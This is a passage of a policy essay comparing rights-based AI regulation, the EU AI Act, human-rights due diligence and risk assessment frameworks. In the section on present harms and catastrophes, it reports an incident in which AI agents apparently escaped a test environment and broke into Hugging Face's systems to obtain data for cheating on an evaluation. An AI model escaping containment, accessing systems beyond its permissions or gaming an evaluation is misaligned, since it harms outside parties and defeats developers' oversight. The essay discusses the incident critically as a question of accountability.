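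Mei and Sag (2025) go further than these critics in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*. They compare EU and US rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation, and conclude that the EU's are not meaningfully rights-based. In their view, the EU uses the language of rights to justify rules whose real purpose is to manage risk and keep institutions stable. They argue that invoking rights is not enough to make the EU's model superior, but they do not conclude that the American model is better.

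The opposing and more common reading, which Mei and Sag associate above all with the law professor Anu Bradford, is that EU technology law rests on fundamental rights. The Act's text supports this reading. Article 1 lists protecting the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights among the Act's purposes, and the 2026 amendment justifies its new bans by citing specific Charter articles, including those on dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. But Article 1 also lists innovation, and the Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Mei and Sag may be wrong about lawmakers' motives and still be right that rights have little effect on what the rules require. For someone rejected by a private employer's software, the Charter matters less than the fact that the employer never had to assess the effect on her rights.

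### The dispute over the code of practice

The same disagreement came up over general-purpose models. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights but does not specify what developers must do about it. The Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice that developers could use to show compliance.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a list that developers could merely consider. Critics, including the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, pointed out that the Act itself names fundamental rights. One argument for the change was that the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, while small models can discriminate too, and much depends on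 how deployers use them.

The final code, published in July 2025, was a compromise. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, when they look for other systemic risks, but they must fully assess only those they themselves identify as systemic.

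## Where the two approaches disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Who can make a company do it?

The Guiding Principles, like the code of practice, largely leave companies to decide what to do about threats to rights. A supporter of the AI Act can therefore argue that a narrow duty backed by a penalty protects people better than a broad one that a company can ignore.

Advocates of due diligence can reply that it need not stay voluntary, since the Guiding Principles call for legislation. The EU tried this with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which entered into force in July 2024 and covers companies' own operations and their value chains around the world. Amendments in force since 18 March 2026 cut the directive back, so that it broadly applies only to EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in net turnover (DLA Piper, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*).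 Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* describes the remaining duties as lighter and starting later. A review clause could widen the scope again (Grant Thornton, *EU Council signs off on agreement to simplify sustainability reporting*, 2026).

CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* explains that the main test for companies based outside the EU is €1.5 billion of turnover within the EU, with no minimum number of employees. If an American developer and a French one each had 2,000 employees and €2 billion of annual turnover in the EU, the directive would cover the American company but not the French one, even if they sold identical models. If each had only €1 billion of turnover there, it would cover neither, however many people their models harmed. The EU's compulsory version of due diligence therefore lacks the universal reach that made the voluntary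 version attractive.

Other laws fill only part of the gap. In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, a student note in the Stanford Technology Law Review, Harvard law student Johnston (2025) examined more than a dozen enacted and pending laws that require companies to look for abuses in their supply chains. Johnston concludes that some already apply to AI companies. But many focus on physical goods rather than services, and the United States has no comprehensive law of this kind. Johnston also argues that AI companies are not complying with the duties they already have.

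Johnston is concerned with harm that occurs before a model reaches its users. In 2023, for example, the press reported that low-paid workers in Kenya had processed violent text to help train ChatGPT. A supply-chain law might help those workers, but it would probably do much less for a job applicant whom the finished model rejects, because the harm to her occurs when the model is used.

No enforcement record yet settles the disagreement. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, and when the EU adopted the amended directive, member states still had to write it into national law. The most informative evidence will be whether authorities penalise companies for assessments that missed something obvious, or only for failing to file one.

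### Does a company that assesses itself change what it does?

Companies know their products better than any regulator and can change them before launch. At a June 2025 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alexandria Walden of Google said that her company's board reviews human rights risks and that a dedicated programme applies its commitments to its products. Elina Thorström of the telecoms company Telenor described a single risk assessment that covers human rights, security, privacy and data governance. These accounts show that large companies can set up the processes that the Guiding Principles call for, but they come from the companies themselves. The panel's written summary records no product that either company withdrew or redesigned because of an assessment.

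At a panel organised by the Global Network Initiative, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance, a founding member of the initiative, argued for leaving due diligence loosely enforced. She suggested that companies may be more willing to identify problems when doing so does not automatically bring a penalty. This is plausible, since a product manager who expects her memo to appear in court will write it more vaguely.

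But an honest memo is of little use if the company can ignore it. Lawmakers could get most of the benefit Kakkar described by punishing companies for failing to look or failing to act on what they found, but never for the finding itself. Her argument is therefore more useful for deciding how to write a due diligence law than as a case against having one.

Customers can also put pressure on developers. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a group of independent experts, published a report on how the Guiding Principles apply to states and businesses that buy or use AI but do not develop it. It examines gaps in current practice, promising examples and ways for victims to obtain a remedy. Sanchez-Graells notes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that it covers both private and public purchasing. The experts also found that states are increasingly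 moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, according to their announcement on ReliefWeb, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

Buyers can influence developers by refusing to buy. If a hospital will not buy a system for sorting emergency patients until it has read the human rights assessment, the developer has a commercial reason to do the assessment well. Promising examples show that buyers can do this, but not how often it makes the product safer.

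Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* cites research that found AI companies honour their voluntary commitments only about 52% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because those were general pledges about self-regulation and the figure does not measure whether human rights assessments work. But it makes it harder to trust companies that say they act on their assessments.

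None of these accounts includes direct evidence that the assessments had an effect. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company followed up, because they need to know what the assessors recommended, and Meta's summary of the India assessment left that out. A company could fix this by publishing each recommendation with a deadline and letting an independent reviewer check a year later. Even if the reviewer found changes, the company might have made them without the assessment. A company with many similar features to launch could test for this by assessing them in random order and comparing complaints about the assessed features with complaints about those not yet assessed. The random order matters because companies tend to assess their riskiest products first, which would skew the comparison.

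None of this clearly favors the AI Act, which lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Under the Act, however, an authority can request their compliance documents.

### Can anyone measure harm to a right?

Numerical thresholds would make assessments easier to check. At a May 2025 session recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), the government adviser Murielle Popa-Fabre described the thresholds China requires a system to meet before it goes on the market. 98% of its training data must be acceptable, it must give acceptable answers to 90% of 1,000 test questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of questions. But someone must first decide which answers are acceptable, and if a government that dislikes criticism makes that decision, a model could pass the test by violating freedom of expression.

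*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) tries to start from the rights instead. Its framework uses the Guiding Principles to evaluate a model's output in three stages. Evaluators first choose a real setting and identify the tasks in which the model could harm someone's rights. They then design metrics for those tasks. The rate of bad outputs is a proxy for likelihood, a severity score is a proxy for scale, and differences in performance between social groups help show scope. Finally, they interpret the results separately for each right.

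The metrics leave out whether the harm can be remedied, because that depends on the organisation using the model. A newspaper with careful editors may catch a false sentence that a website without editors would publish. Evaluators consider this only in the final stage, so a model has no single human rights score for every use.

Likelihood also depends on how often people use the model for the task. Suppose a newsroom has a model write 100 articles and 10,000 headlines a month. If 5% of the articles and 1% of the headlines contain a serious falsehood, the newsroom gets five false articles and 100 false headlines. An evaluator who looked only at error rates would focus on the articles, even though the headlines produce more falsehoods.

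Raman and colleagues tried the framework on political journalism, using five publicly available models. They chose Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio were eating people's pets. The models had to write about the claim from different editorial stances and with different framings. The evaluators identified three ways in which a model could damage readers' access to information:

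- repeating the claim without indicating that it was false
- leaving it out or playing it down
- denying it without giving evidence

They also looked for political slant, which they treated as a risk to freedom of thought.

The test improves on asking assessors for their impressions, because another team can repeat it and compare models. The part on access to information is more convincing than the part on freedom of thought. Many people choose to buy partisan newspapers, so a slanted article does not obviously interfere with anyone's freedom of thought. The test also uses a single, famous falsehood that the debate's moderators corrected on air, so a model might handle it well and still repeat a new rumour about a less prominent group. Finally, the test examines only what models write, although the harm depends on what readers come to believe and do.

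A good next step would be to test whether the scores predict harm after deployment, for example whether the models that score worst lead to more corrections and complaints. Researchers could also test whether separate teams give the same output the same severity score. The same questions apply to the AI Act, because its definition of risk also depends on severity.

Some harms may not fit either method. At the June 2025 panel, Richard Ringfield of BSR said many of AI's biggest effects, such as transforming education and employment, would fall on society rather than on individuals. Kakkar answered that people are already reinterpreting rights for groups, as with group privacy and community rights over data. That helps when there is an identifiable group, but less so if AI slowly makes a whole country worse at writing, because no particular person or community has an obvious claim.

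### Present harms and rare catastrophes

The disagreement about which harms count goes beyond due diligence and the AI Act. In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, argue that public debate focuses on "imagined future catastrophes" such as runaway systems and human extinction, and neglects what AI is doing to people now.

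Their argument is mainly about responsibility. They write that companies and experts describe risk as an objective property of a model, although people chose which dangers to name and measure. If the danger lies in the model, the solution looks technical and falls to the laboratories that built it. People then overlook the questions of who is accountable and who owes a remedy. Domino and Weedon similarly complain that words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" direct attention to reducing the company's risk rather than to the people harmed.

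One of their examples is an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data for cheating on an evaluation. News reports described a rogue agent. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but identified several human decisions about design and configuration that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May.

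The example strongly supports their point about responsibility. Due diligence would have prompted useful questions, such as which outsiders an escape could harm and who had the authority to stop the experiment after a warning. But the example also makes the word "imagined" harder to defend, because software escaped its developer's control and attacked another company, a small instance of the loss of control that some people fear.

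People concerned with human rights can also take the risk of extinction seriously. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared the fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence (Türk 2026, *HRC63*). He called for agreed red lines and independent verification, and in the same passage raised AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

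On paper, due diligence can easily deal with a small chance of extinction. Extinction would violate everyone's right to life and could not be remedied, so it scores the maximum on every part of severity. The Guiding Principles count potential harm, so a company that took them literally would make extinction its first priority.

If assessors ignored likelihood, a far-fetched route to extinction would outrank a certain and serious harm to a thousand people. They therefore have to take likelihood into account, but for extinction they have no track record to base an estimate on. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance means eight million. Two careful assessors could differ by that much without either being able to show that the other was wrong.

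The rest of the due-diligence cycle works less well for extinction risk. A company cannot track how well its response to extinction worked, and a complaints channel or compensation fund is useless if nobody survives. It can study lesser failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and treat them as warnings. It could also decide not to build the system, but then it may lose to a company that continues, and it has little leverage over competitors. A rule that binds all companies at once seems much better suited to this problem.

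The AI Act provides only part of such a rule. As The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out, it bans only certain uses of AI on other people and does not ban any capabilities. Its rules on systemic risk require developers of the most capable models to look for such dangers and reduce them, but set no fixed point at which a developer must stop. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree binding limits by the end of 2026, but a year later there was no such agreement.

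Domino and Weedon may still be right that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Their two case studies show how companies and the press framed particular incidents, but a comparison of where money, staff and lawmakers' time go would be stronger evidence.

### Attempts to combine the two

Human Rights Council Resolution 63/15, adopted in October 2026 and sponsored by thirteen states from four UN regions, brings due diligence into general guidance for states. Yuval Shany, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI, says its preamble calls for human-rights due diligence and impact assessment to help states and businesses find and address harm. The operative paragraphs reaffirm that international law applies to AI and call on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. The Council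 cannot bind states, so the resolution's practical effect depends on what governments do with it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further by producing the first binding international treaty on AI. Negotiators had a first draft in the summer of 2022 and a final text in March 2024. By May 2025 the signatories included the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, though signatories are not bound by the treaty until they ratify it. Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, conceded at the May 2025 session that the treaty was not perfect, and said that lack of time had pushed negotiators towards abstract principles. Campaigners had pressed for protection without blanket exemptions or a double standard for public and private bodies, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as quoted by Access Now.

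HUDERIA, the guidance that accompanies the treaty, is more concrete. It is a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the system's life. Assessors judge scale, scope, probability and reversibility, and they bring together developers, policymakers and the people affected. Scale, scope and reversibility correspond closely to severity in the Guiding Principles. Considering probability makes it easier to set far-fetched dangers aside, but assessors could rank a very unlikely catastrophe too low if they simply average the four factors. Because HUDERIA includes democracy and the rule of law, it also covers some of the harm to society that Ringfield worried about.

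The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of the UK Parliament, made the most detailed proposal for combining the two approaches in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). The committee objected that large developers can pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot or prevent harm. It wants an AI bill that sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and requires prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's announcement of the report, the bill would also impose due diligence duties at every stage of the supply chain, which would vary with a company's role and the gravity of the risk. A single regulator could punish companies that break the rules.

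*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposed bans would also cover very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". So a human rights committee has proposed a limit on capabilities, which the AI Act's bans lack, alongside protection against biased decisions and face recognition.

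In Rijo's account, the due diligence duties apply to high-risk systems. A company would then have to look for unexpected harm only after someone had classified its product as dangerous, yet due diligence is most useful for finding dangers that nobody has listed. Parliament could avoid this problem by requiring a short initial assessment of every system and a full one only where the first finds cause for concern.

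The government has not said whether it will legislate along these lines. Its response was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when ten campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).
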